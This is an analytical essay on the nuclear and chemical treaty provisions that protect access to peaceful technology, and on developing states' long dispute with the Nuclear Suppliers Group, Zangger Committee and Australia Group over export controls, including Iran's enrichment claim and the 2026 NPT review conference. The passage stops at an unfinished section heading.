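# Treaty rights of access to technology and the dispute over supplier groups, from nuclear and chemical goods to AI chips

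## The access clauses and the supplier groups

Two arms control treaties both restrict a technology and protect their parties' access to it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, confines nuclear weapons to five states, and its Article IV protects every party's peaceful use of nuclear energy. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its parties, and its Article XI protects peaceful trade in chemicals. States whose firms export nuclear and chemical goods have also formed supplier groups, informal bodies that agree on common export controls. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states that negotiates as a bloc at treaty conferences, has argued for decades that the supplier groups withhold the access that these articles promise. The suppliers reply that their controls carry out the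 treaties and give exporters the confidence to trade. The dispute now extends to the specialised chips that train and run AI models. There are proposals for an international agreement to limit or monitor large concentrations of these chips, and a state that imports its chips would have reason to want an access clause in it.

### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet that test. Under Article I, these five undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state acquire them. Under Article II, all other parties undertake not to receive nuclear weapons,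 make them or seek help in making them. Article III also requires these other parties to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material in plants that the state built without foreign help.

The states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty received two undertakings in exchange. Article VI commits all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and Article IV covers peaceful nuclear technology.

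The treaty contains its own export control. Under Article III, paragraph 2, no party may supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. Paragraph 3 requires safeguards to comply with Article IV and avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development. Goodman (2026), who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for thirty years before retiring in 2025, points out in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that the developing states do not contest this control. They object to controls that go further.

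### Article IV

Under the first paragraph, nothing in the treaty affects the parties' "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The parties hold this right "without discrimination" and must exercise it in conformity with Articles I and II. On Goodman's reading, the drafters recognised a right that states already had as part of their sovereignty over natural resources, and neither enlarged it nor shielded programmes that run in secret or make weapons. The paragraph names no particular technology, so it neither expressly permits nor expressly bans enrichment and reprocessing, the two fuel processes that can also yield weapons material. This leaves room for Iran's claim to a right to enrich.

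In the first sentence of the second paragraph, all parties promise to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials, and scientific and technological information, and each has the right to take part in it. The second sentence requires parties "in a position to do so" to co-operate in developing peaceful applications further, especially in the territory of non-nuclear-weapon states and with regard to the needs of developing areas. They may do this alone or through international organisations, so a contribution to IAEA assistance projects counts. The paragraph specifies no items, quantities, prices or deadlines, and Goodman, citing the negotiating record, considers this omission deliberate.

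The next article, Article V, covers peaceful nuclear explosions, which some governments in the 1960s expected to use for excavation and mining. The parties promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits on a non-discriminatory basis, through an international body on which those states would have adequate representation. The charge was to be as low as possible and exclude research costs. The drafters of the NPT were evidently able to write terms of supply when they wanted to.

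### Liberty and claim

A "right" of access can be either a liberty or a claim. A homeowner has a liberty to repaint her house. She wrongs nobody by doing it, but the neighbour who owns the only long ladder in the street need not lend it to her. If he has promised her the ladder for Saturday, she has a claim, because he now has a duty to lend it. The duty might also be one of restraint, such as a promise not to talk other owners out of lending. Her claim is enforceable only if she can take a broken promise to somebody with the power to order a remedy.

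The first paragraph of Article IV reads most naturally as a liberty that the treaty itself cannot be cited to restrict. The second paragraph puts a duty on other parties, so it must contain a claim of some kind. But the duty to "facilitate" an exchange requires something between not interfering and supplying the goods, and much of the argument has been about how much. The treaty provides no court or panel to hear a complaint about a refused sale, though parties can complain at the review conferences, which they have held about every five years.

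### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Article XI

The CWC does not divide its parties into two classes. Each undertakes "never under any circumstances", in the words of Article I that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts* reproduces, to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons. Many of the chemicals that go into such weapons also go into ordinary products, so the drafters banned the weapon outright and regulated the chemicals by list. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, explain the lists on behalf of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty:

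- Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Parties may transfer them only to one another, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and within a ceiling of one tonne. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least thirty days ahead.
- Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, a chemical for dyeing textiles. Since April 2000 parties may trade these chemicals only with other parties.
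- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in large quantities, such as phosgene for plastics and triethanolamine for cosmetics and cement. Parties may sell them to outsiders too, against a certificate that names the end user and rules out resale.

The Convention sets no general limit on quantities of chemicals in the second and third schedules, and governments report their imports and exports each year. Its strictest trade rules for industrial chemicals therefore apply to trade with states outside the treaty, few of which remain now that it has 193 parties.

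Article XI, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*, is longer and more specific than its nuclear counterpart. Under paragraph 1, parties must implement the Convention in a way that avoids hampering their economic or technological development and their co-operation in peaceful chemistry, including the exchange of chemicals and equipment. Paragraph 2 opens with a reservation, "Subject to the provisions of this Convention", and keeps the general rules of international law intact. Five items follow:

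- (a) Parties have the right, alone or together, to research, develop, produce, acquire, retain, transfer and use chemicals. This is a liberty.
- (b) Parties undertake to facilitate, and have the right to take part in, the "fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and information for permitted purposes. The formula comes almost unchanged from the NPT.
- (c) Parties shall not maintain "among themselves" any restrictions that would impede peaceful trade and the spread of chemical knowledge, if those restrictions are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". Restrictions in other international agreements count.
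- (d) Parties shall not use the Convention as grounds for measures that it neither provides for nor permits, and shall not use another agreement to pursue an objective inconsistent with it.
- (e) Parties undertake to review their existing rules on chemical trade and make them consistent with the Convention's "object and purpose".

Item (c) has no counterpart in the NPT and comes closest to prohibiting supplier groups. It covers "any restrictions", so members' licensing rules are not exempt just because their group is informal. But the word "incompatible" is open to dispute. An importing state can argue that refusing a fellow party conflicts with the duty in item (b), while a supplier state can argue that Article I requires it to keep weapon ingredients from a suspect buyer. Item (e) is similarly ambiguous, since a government might make its rules consistent with the Convention by repealing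 a control or by introducing one.

### The groups

The first supplier group arose from a gap in the NPT. Article III restricts exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, but the treaty does not define the phrase. According to the Zangger Committee (2026), in a paper for that year's NPT review conference, fifteen states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle a definition and agree on conditions of export "on a basis of fair commercial competition". The conditions apply to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. In 1974 the IAEA published the group's "trigger list", so called because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. The committee now has 39 members, including China and Russia, and all are parties to the treaty and able to supply listed goods.

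India's test of a nuclear device in 1974 led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) by showing that a buyer could misuse technology transferred for peaceful purposes. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London in 1975. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the group's own account of what followed. The members published guidelines in 1978, then let the group lie dormant until 1991. They revived it after evidence emerged that an NPT party had pursued a secret weapons programme using dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses and which the guidelines did not cover. In 1992 they adopted a second list for such items. They also required non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities as a condition of any future supply of trigger-list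 goods.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group went further in 1994, adopting a principle that an exporting government should authorise a transfer only if satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever treaties the buyer has joined. From then on, joining the NPT and accepting full safeguards were not enough to secure a sale. Yet in 2008 the group's members allowed trade with India's safeguarded civil nuclear facilities, although India has never joined the NPT.

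The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) lists 48 participating governments, which include middle-income countries as well as rich ones. South Africa chaired the 2025 plenary. Argentina, as chair in 2026, told the NPT review conference that the group contributes to the exercise of the "inalienable right", the phrase importing countries favour. China is also a member, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), credited the group with an active role in preventing proliferation.

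The third body, the Australia Group, dates from 1985. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) reports that a United Nations investigation into the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war had found that precursor chemicals and equipment came from several Western states. Fifteen countries and the European Commission responded by drawing up a common control list. They tightened their controls after Western firms helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the late 1980s, and extended the controls to biological weapons in 1991. Australia permanently chairs the group and hosts its secretariat. In June 2026 its members were 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group, 2026). India, the newest member, joined in 2018. Russia and China are not members. A country can also declare that it follows the guidelines without joining. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and the Australia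 Group (2025) reports that Albania has since done the same.

### From a common list to a refusal

Suppose a dye factory in an importing state orders thiodiglycol, which is also a precursor of mustard gas, from a firm in an Australia Group country. The group's members have agreed by consensus to put the chemical on their common list, and the exporter's government has written that list into its own law. EU members use a single EU list, which combines the lists of all the export control groups. The firm must therefore apply for a licence, and national officials weigh the buyer, the stated use and the risk of diversion. The group's secretariat maintains in *Australia Group*, a chapter for the World Trade Organization, that listing a chemical does not automatically ban its export and that members deny an export only when they have a particular concern about weapons.

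If the officials refuse on that ground, they notify the other members in confidence. Under the group's "no undercut" policy, those members have committed themselves not to approve an "essentially identical" sale without first consulting the government that refused, though they may still approve it afterwards. The NSG adopted a similar rule for dual-use items in 1992. The dye works takes no part in the consultation and may never learn that it took place. Governments can also stop the sale of an unlisted item if they suspect that it will serve a weapons programme, under a "catch-all" mechanism that has been in the NSG's guidelines since 2004.

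The three groups' guidelines are not legally binding on their members, so a government that ignored a common list would break a political commitment but not a treaty. Exporting firms, however, are bound by the list through their own country's law. In 2004, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 also obliged all states to maintain effective export controls, though it did not prescribe any group's list. Each refusal of a licence is legally the act of one government, not of the group, so a refused buyer has no group decision to challenge.

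### The word "cartel"

Critics call the groups cartels. Brockmann describes the Australia Group's efforts to counter its image as a "secret, exclusive, cartel-like structure". The NSG acknowledges complaints that it imposes requirements on states that did not help write them.

The word "cartel" fits in some respects. A cartel is an agreement among competing sellers to stop competing on some point, and under the no-undercut policy a member does not approve a sale that another member has refused, at least until the two have talked. This keeps the refusing government's exporters from losing the order merely because their officials were stricter. The Zangger Committee's early concern with fair commercial competition had the same logic. Only sellers write the rules. A candidate for the Australia Group must make, export or tranship listed goods, and a candidate for the NSG must be able to supply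 the goods on its list. The members also deliberate in private.

In other respects the word "cartel" is misleading, because the members coordinate refusals but do not fix prices, set production quotas or divide up markets. The NSG denies having any mechanism for limiting supply. Members publish their control lists and urge other states to adopt them, and when a member refuses a licence, its own industry loses a sale. But a refusal could also protect that industry by keeping a future competitor from learning the trade. The Australia Group's secretariat denies any intention to favour its members' industries, but outsiders cannot easily check this because the refusals that members report to one another are confidential.

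## The importers' case under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

At NPT review conferences, the importing states argue through the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the Treaty, with one member reading out a text that all have adopted. Uganda gave the group's opening statement at the 2026 conference, and the group submitted nine updated working papers, according to the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026). India and Pakistan belong to the Movement but have no part in these texts because they have not joined the treaty. South Africa and Belarus are members of the group, although both also take part in the NSG.

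The Non-Aligned Movement's *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2019) lays out the case in 25 paragraphs. The Non-Aligned Movement (2025) submitted a paper with the same title for the 2026 review cycle, and Indonesia repeated the main points on the group's behalf in New York on 4 May 2026.

### The argument step by step

The working papers do not number their premises, but the reasoning runs as follows:

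1. Every party has an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy, and nobody may interpret the treaty in a way that affects it.
2. The right covers the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing.
3. The promise to "facilitate" exchange is an obligation, which falls on developed states in particular.
4. For trade with a party, the treaty sets one condition, which is IAEA safeguards.
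5. A few exporting states have added further conditions that the importing states never negotiated.
6. Those conditions breach the treaty.

Suppose a developing state with safeguards on all its nuclear material orders centrifuge parts for a small enrichment plant, and the exporting government refuses because it doubts the buyer's intentions. Non-Aligned states argue that the buyer has a right to build the plant, that the exporter has a duty to help, and that the buyer has already met the treaty's only condition. In their view, the exporter's doubts do not justify a refusal, because the IAEA is responsible for verifying that the programme is peaceful.

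An "inalienable" right is one that its holder cannot give up, which counters the obvious reply that states bargained away part of their nuclear freedom when they joined the treaty. The Movement's 2019 paper also quotes Article IV's qualifying words "in conformity with articles I and II", so the Movement accepts that the right has limits and does not protect a weapons programme.

The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), which Indonesia read to the committee on peaceful uses, claims a "sovereign right" to a full national fuel cycle. The movement made the same claim in a working paper for the 2015 review cycle. The 2019 paper defends this claim by arguing that the treaty does not prohibit the transfer or use of any peaceful technology on the grounds of its "sensitivity". Exporters use that word for enrichment and reprocessing, but it does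 not appear in the treaty. On this view, an exporter that sells reactors but withholds centrifuges is applying a distinction it invented itself.

The treaty's silence on enrichment supports a freedom to enrich better than it supports a right to buy the equipment, because a treaty can permit the sale of a centrifuge plant without requiring it. Any duty to supply has to come from the word "facilitate", which the Non-Aligned Movement interprets broadly. In its view, all parties, "developed ones in particular", are to provide equipment, material and technology when IAEA members request them. It also holds that non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty should receive preferential treatment, with particular attention to developing countries.

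The Non-Aligned Movement's demands have varied in scope. In 2019 it called for the removal of restrictions "incompatible with the provisions of the Treaty". Few exporters would object to that, since they maintain that their controls are compatible. In 2026 it asked the conference to reject "any restrictions" on the exchange of goods and information required for peaceful uses. Read literally, this would forbid exporters to refuse any sale that turned out to be peaceful, even though licensing officials must decide before anyone knows whether it will.

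### Why safeguards should be enough

The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) to the committee on non-proliferation describes IAEA safeguards under Article III as providing the "credible assurances" that allow parties to trade. The Movement therefore argues that exporters should put no restrictions on transfers to parties with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a state's nuclear material. It considers any such restriction "inconsistent with the letter and spirit of the Treaty".

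The Non-Aligned Movement also resists additions to safeguards. In *Safeguards* (2025), it insists on a clear distinction between legal obligations and "voluntary confidence-building measures", and opposes turning the voluntary measures into duties. The main example of a voluntary measure is the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared nuclear work. In 2011, however, the NSG made a protocol one of its criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, with an exception for states under a regional inspection arrangement. A state that declines the protocol may therefore lose access to the technology. This is perhaps the clearest case of a supplier group attaching a condition that the treaty does not contain.

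Yet the Movement also accepts that exporters have duties of their own. Its 2019 paper endorses the 2010 review conference's call for all parties to ensure that their nuclear exports do not "directly or indirectly" assist the development of weapons. An exporter can hardly ensure this without assessing the buyer. If the IAEA has found nothing wrong but the exporter's own intelligence service has, the two instructions conflict, and the Non-Aligned papers do not say which should take precedence. The secret programme that revived the NSG in 1991 showed that this can happen.

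The complaint about discrimination is harder to answer. The Non-Aligned Movement wants stricter controls on states outside the treaty. In 2019 it called for a "total and complete prohibition" on nuclear transfers to them, and it says that some have obtained material and know-how for weapons, in particular from nuclear-weapon states. In its 2026 statements, it would allow trade with a non-party that accepted comprehensive safeguards. Either rule would have barred the sales to India that the NSG permitted in 2008, because India is outside the treaty and keeps part of its nuclear programme outside safeguards. A party that has renounced nuclear weapons and opened all its nuclear material to inspection can still be refused on suspicion, while India, which has tested nuclear weapons, can buy. It is hard to see how this arrangement satisfies any reading of "without discrimination".

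The Movement also objects on procedural grounds. It holds that arrangements to control proliferation should be transparent, open to every state and negotiated multilaterally. The NSG falls short of that because it meets in private and admits only sellers. Indonesia's statement on peaceful uses extended the concern to small modular reactors, a newer type that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. The group fears that these reactors will bring "new benchmarks" for buyers, and asks that they not redefine access to nuclear energy.

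Part of the case concerns aid rather than trade. The IAEA's technical co-operation programme trains staff and supplies equipment in fields such as cancer treatment and agriculture, and the Movement calls it the main vehicle for transferring peaceful nuclear technology. Iran's *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024) points out that voluntary contributions pay for this programme, while the IAEA's regular budget pays for safeguards. Donors can therefore cut the assistance for political reasons, but not the inspections. The argument is only that both halves of the exchange should have equally secure funding, so it does not depend on any disputed reading of Article IV.

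### The campaign from the 1970s to 2010

The NSG's 1978 guidelines asked suppliers to exercise restraint in transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology, a limit that Article III does not contain. Developing states took their objections to bodies where they had a vote. In 1980 the IAEA's governing board set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply, open to all the agency's members, to write principles that buyers could rely on. The committee suspended its work in 1987 without agreeing on them. A United Nations conference on peaceful nuclear co-operation, held in Geneva that spring, also ended without agreement on principles.

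According to Iran, the final documents of the 1985, 2000 and 2010 review conferences all say that states should respect each country's "choices and decisions" in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, without jeopardising its fuel-cycle policies or co-operation agreements. Importing states cite this as agreed confirmation that a national fuel cycle is a matter for the state concerned. Whether a final document is legally binding is a separate question. Even at face value, the wording protects a state's decision to build an enrichment plant but does not mention sellers. An exporting government could also argue that declining to sell centrifuges is one of its own choices about nuclear energy.

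The exporters gained endorsements at the same conferences. The Zangger Committee, which interprets the treaty's export rule, collects the conferences' statements about its work in a paper reprinted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. In 1975 the parties attached particular importance to the suppliers' requirement that buyers outside the treaty promise not to divert their purchases to weapons. In the 1985 document, from which importers take the language on choices and decisions, the parties also asked that improvements to the committee's list keep pace with technology. They reached agreement on that document partly by "agreeing to disagree", a device that *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, credits to the conference president, Mohamed Shaker. The 1990 conference produced no final document, but its committee on safeguards agreed to urge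 all states to adopt the Zangger Committee's conditions when dealing with non-parties.

These endorsements give the suppliers' case only limited support. The conditions the conferences praised apply mainly to sales to states outside the treaty, for which the importing states also want strict rules. The endorsements do not show that the parties accepted the NSG's later practice of refusing to supply a fellow party that complies with its safeguards obligations.

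In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. One of the principles they adopted alongside the extension was that "transparency in nuclear export controls should be promoted" through dialogue and co-operation among all interested parties. This gave importing states a right to an explanation, but no seat in the supplier groups and no review of a refusal. In 2001 the Zangger Committee began an outreach programme, which it describes as informal, technical and open only to treaty parties, and says "will not be a political dialogue". Importing states can use the meetings to learn how the trigger list works, but not to pursue the political question they have raised since the 1970s, whether a few exporters may set conditions for everyone else.

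The parties last agreed on a text in 2010, when they adopted an action plan. Action 51 asked them to eliminate undue constraints on nuclear transfers that are inconsistent with the treaty. The plan did not define which constraints are undue, and this is in dispute. Iran's 2024 paper cites action 51 as grounds for swiftly removing "restrictions" and leaves out the qualification, which the Movement's 2019 paper keeps.

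### Iran's claim to enrichment

Iran, which ratified the treaty in 1970 and belongs to the Movement, argues from the same premises but applies them to its own programme. Its 2024 paper asserts that the rights in Article IV extend to enrichment and reprocessing, and that Iran has been pursuing a full national fuel cycle under them. It calls restrictions on transfers a "clear and gross violation" of the article, which is stronger language than the Movement uses. In *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), Iran's mission in Vienna accuses a group of states of having worked for decades to "demonise" parts of the right.

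Iran's record with the inspectors complicates the importers' case. In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, after inspectors learned of nuclear material and enrichment work that it had failed to report. The Board referred the matter to the United Nations Security Council in 2006. The Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment and then imposed sanctions, in a series of resolutions that ran until 2010. Unlike the NSG's guidelines, the Council's demands bind members of the United Nations even where another treaty gives them rights.

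The Security Council's Resolution 2231 of July 2015, reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, endorsed an agreement under which Iran limited its enrichment in return for the lifting of sanctions. Its preamble lists the earlier resolutions and also recalls the right of parties to peaceful nuclear energy in conformity with Articles I and II. MP-IDSA's *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* argues that the agreement normalised safeguarded enrichment by a non-nuclear-weapon state, contrary to an existing norm of denial. That norm was never uniform, because Germany, Japan and the Netherlands were already enriching under safeguards. This supports Iran's complaint of discrimination, though none of the three had a finding against it comparable to the one against Iran.

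Iran disputes the finding's relevance. In a 2024 paper, it asks the parties to agree that no state should be limited in exercising its rights "based on allegations of non-compliance", and to end all restrictions on transfers to any party with a comprehensive safeguards agreement "in force". Iran has had such an agreement in force since 1974, and breaching it did not terminate it. Under this test, Iran would have qualified for unrestricted supply even when the Board found it non-compliant in 2005. The Movement's own wording, "States Parties with comprehensive safeguards agreements", has the same defect. The Movement adds that the agency's inspectors must first report any non-compliance factually, a reasonable protection against politically motivated accusations, but it does not say that exporters may stop selling after such a report.

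Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. Iran's government has since argued that states which bomb safeguarded sites have lost any standing to lecture others on the treaty. Its mission in Geneva complained in March 2026 that both attacks came in the middle of negotiations with Washington. Iran also argues that the attacks halted inspections. Its *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026), circulated in June against a Western draft, quotes the IAEA's Director General as saying that the agency stopped verification when the June 2025 attacks began and had decided by the end of that month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

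That evidence partly explains why inspectors could not account for Iran's nuclear material after June 2025, but it cannot explain the earlier record. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance for a second time on 12 June 2025, the day before the first Israeli strikes, because of unresolved questions about undeclared material.

The attacks have also put Iran's membership in question. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* reports that members of parliament introduced a withdrawal bill in March 2026. The foreign ministry's spokesman confirmed this but repeated that Iran does not seek nuclear weapons. Iran still submitted five working papers to the review conference after the war began. According to a commentary in the Iranian newspaper Iran Daily, Iran invoked Article IV in these papers and argued that attacks on safeguarded facilities violate the logic of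 the treaty.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The conference opened in New York on 27 April, after three preparatory meetings that had agreed on nothing of substance. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe a dispute on the first day, when the United States led a lengthy objection to the Non-Aligned states' nomination of Iran for one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidencies. Over the following weeks, many Western states wanted the conference to express concern at the Board's finding, while Iran and others wanted it to address the bombing of safeguarded plants.

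The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft unusually early and repeatedly shortened it, from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the versions. The final draft kept a section on peaceful uses and general language on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities. The heaviest cuts were to the text on disarmament, which lost its references to no first use and the modernisation of arsenals. The first draft dealt at length with Iran's non-compliance and the attacks on its facilities, but a single paragraph replaced that discussion, in square brackets to show that it had not been agreed.

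*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reproduces the bracketed paragraph, which expressed serious concern about unresolved non-compliance with safeguards and called for a prompt return to compliance. It ended, "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Article II already forbids all three to every non-nuclear-weapon state, so the sentence added no duty, but it singled out Iran. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected to the removal of an earlier draft's condemnation of the attacks.

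On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft to a decision, so no delegation had to block it in public. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final draft and blamed Iran for "holding Treaty members hostage". Viet called the Iran paragraph "a very important reason" for the failure, but said more than one section had caused difficulties. Russia had opposed any mention of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which it occupies. Many non-nuclear-weapon states thought the disarmament section too weak to be worth defending. Elbahtimy found widespread indifference to the final text even among the treaty's traditional supporters, so agreement on the Iran paragraph might not have been enough for consensus.

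It was the third review conference in a row to end without a final document, and the next will not meet until 2031. The 2010 language on undue constraints therefore remains the latest that all parties have accepted.

### Iran and the older dispute

None of the three accounts of the conference lists export controls among the issues that prevented agreement. The paragraph that contributed most to the collapse mentioned neither enrichment nor the right to peaceful use. The collapse therefore does not show whether the parties accepted or rejected the Non-Aligned complaint about supply.

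The two disputes concern different rights. Iran mainly defends a liberty, to run enrichment plants it has already built, against demands from the Security Council, pressure from Washington and military attack. In its general statement to the conference, Iran complained that the United States was forcing it to abandon the fuel cycle altogether. The older grievance, which began with the guidelines of the 1970s, is about a claim: states that have not built such plants, and may only want reactors or laboratory equipment, say that exporters owe them co-operation. A settlement with Iran would not resolve that grievance. Abolishing the NSG would not settle Iran's case either, since its enrichment no longer depends on an exporter's consent.

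Governments also divide differently from one dispute to the next. In September 2026 fifteen states, including Belarus, Brazil, China, Russia and South Africa, issued a joint statement, which Iran (2026) has published, at the IAEA's General Conference. It called for the prohibition of attacks on safeguarded nuclear sites. All five of the named states are members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and supporting the statement does not prevent them from refusing to sell parts for a safeguarded plant.

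The Non-Aligned Movement sometimes links the general right to nuclear technology with the dispute over Iran. Uganda's statement asserted the right to a full fuel cycle, the inviolability of peaceful facilities and the need to respect the timelines of Resolution 2231, under which the remaining restrictions on Iran were to expire in October 2025. By then, three European states had invoked a clause in the resolution to restore the earlier sanctions, a step that Iran, Russia and China reject. The Movement was also cautious about assured fuel supply in 2026, but for reasons that have little to do with Iran. Suppliers have offered guaranteed fuel deliveries partly so that buyers will not need their own enrichment plants, and the Movement insists that any such scheme preserve the right to build them.

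## The importers' case against the Australia Group

The importing states have a stronger treaty text to argue from in the chemical field than in the nuclear field. To argue from Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that supplier groups should end, they have to rely almost entirely on one verb, "facilitate". Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) contains the same verb, but it also deals directly with trade restrictions.

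### What the drafters added in 1992

Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 promised to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange", but exporting states still formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group. The negotiators who finished the CWC in 1992 kept the formula and added undertakings that neither older treaty contains, including those on restrictions that parties maintain "among themselves", singly or by international agreement, and on the review of existing trade rules. The preamble in the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) also expresses a desire "to promote free trade in chemicals". An importing state can fairly ask what these additions were for if exporters were free to carry on as before.

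The Convention's structure also supports the importers' case. It imposes the same ban on all its parties, so an exporter cannot justify a refusal by a difference in status like the one between nuclear-weapon states and other parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also has its own detailed rules on trade in the chemicals that matter most.

### From the wording to the end of the controls

Suppose the dye works whose order for thiodiglycol required an Australia Group licence is in a state that has joined the Convention, declared its chemical plants and admitted inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Convention requires only annual declarations for sales of thiodiglycol between parties. The exporting government still requires a licence, because the chemical is on the group's common list, and refuses to grant one.

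The importers argue that the licence requirement is a restriction one party maintains against another. It impedes trade in a chemical for the textile industry, and the Convention counts industrial use as a peaceful purpose. Because the parties undertook to facilitate such trade, the importers conclude that the restriction is incompatible with the parties' obligations, and that the exporting government should have recognised this when it reviewed its rules. The same argument would apply to almost any licence, because almost every state is now a party. The group could then apply its chemical controls only to the few states outside the Convention, and the Convention already restricts trade with them.

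The Convention's rules on sales to non-parties give the importers a further argument. While the OPCW was still in preparation, an editorial, *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, suggested that the group could share its experience of export controls, since such controls "are required by the CWC itself". The editorial gave end-use certificates as an example, but the Convention requires these for sales to non-parties. Its drafters evidently knew how to require a check on the buyer, and they did not require one for sales between parties.

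An exporter may still distrust a particular buyer. The Non-Aligned parties and China answer that the judgment belongs to the OPCW, which they call the "competent international organisation" for verifying compliance, and they object to accusations that rest on media reports. Instead of refusing the sale, a suspicious government can use the Convention to demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in another party's territory. No government used this right in the Convention's first twenty-five years. That seems to weaken the case of exporters who say they have grounds for suspicion, although a licensing officer with a few weeks to decide on one shipment is unlikely to want an international incident.

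The importers' argument is weakest on the word "incompatible". The Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by intention: a toxic chemical or its precursor is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. If a dye works that orders thiodiglycol is a front for a mustard gas programme, the thiodiglycol is legally a chemical weapon, and Article I, on which the suppliers base their defence, forbids transferring it.

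### The undertaking of August 1992

The Convention does not mention the Australia Group. This was a problem for developing states at the Conference on Disarmament, the 39-state body in Geneva that negotiated the treaty by consensus. If they accepted the general wording of Article XI, the exporters might join the Convention and still keep their common list.

In June 1992 Ambassador von Wagner of Germany, who chaired the committee on chemical weapons, offered a compromise text. By August, in the last days of the talks, delegations were arguing over late amendments to it. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du désarmement* (1992) contains the speeches of 6 August. Canada's ambassador complained that most of the amendments revived old positions and asked why their sponsors had not withdrawn them. The Finnish delegate thought two or three might improve the text slightly.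 Britain's ambassador discussed seven matters of particular importance to his government, beginning with challenge inspections but not including trade in chemicals.

That month the members of the Australia Group made a joint statement on trade to the Conference. They undertook to review their controls on chemicals and equipment in light of how the Convention was being implemented, with the declared aim of removing the controls for parties in full compliance. The statement offered each side something it could not get from the treaty text. Exporters avoided a clause dissolving their group, and governments that wanted such a clause received a public commitment to lift the controls for states that kept to the ban. On 10 August the committee had a revised draft, which became the Convention.

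It is hard to establish how much of the agreement was due to the statement. Article XI was one part of a large package, and Britain, Canada and Chile all told the Conference that they were accepting things they disliked. But the importers had reason to believe that the controls were temporary. *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, written by Timothy McCormack at the University of Melbourne in 1993, described the group as "a measure to slow proliferation until the Convention enters into force". McCormack was sympathetic to the group, and an Australian foreign ministry official had helped him with the article.

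### What became of the promise

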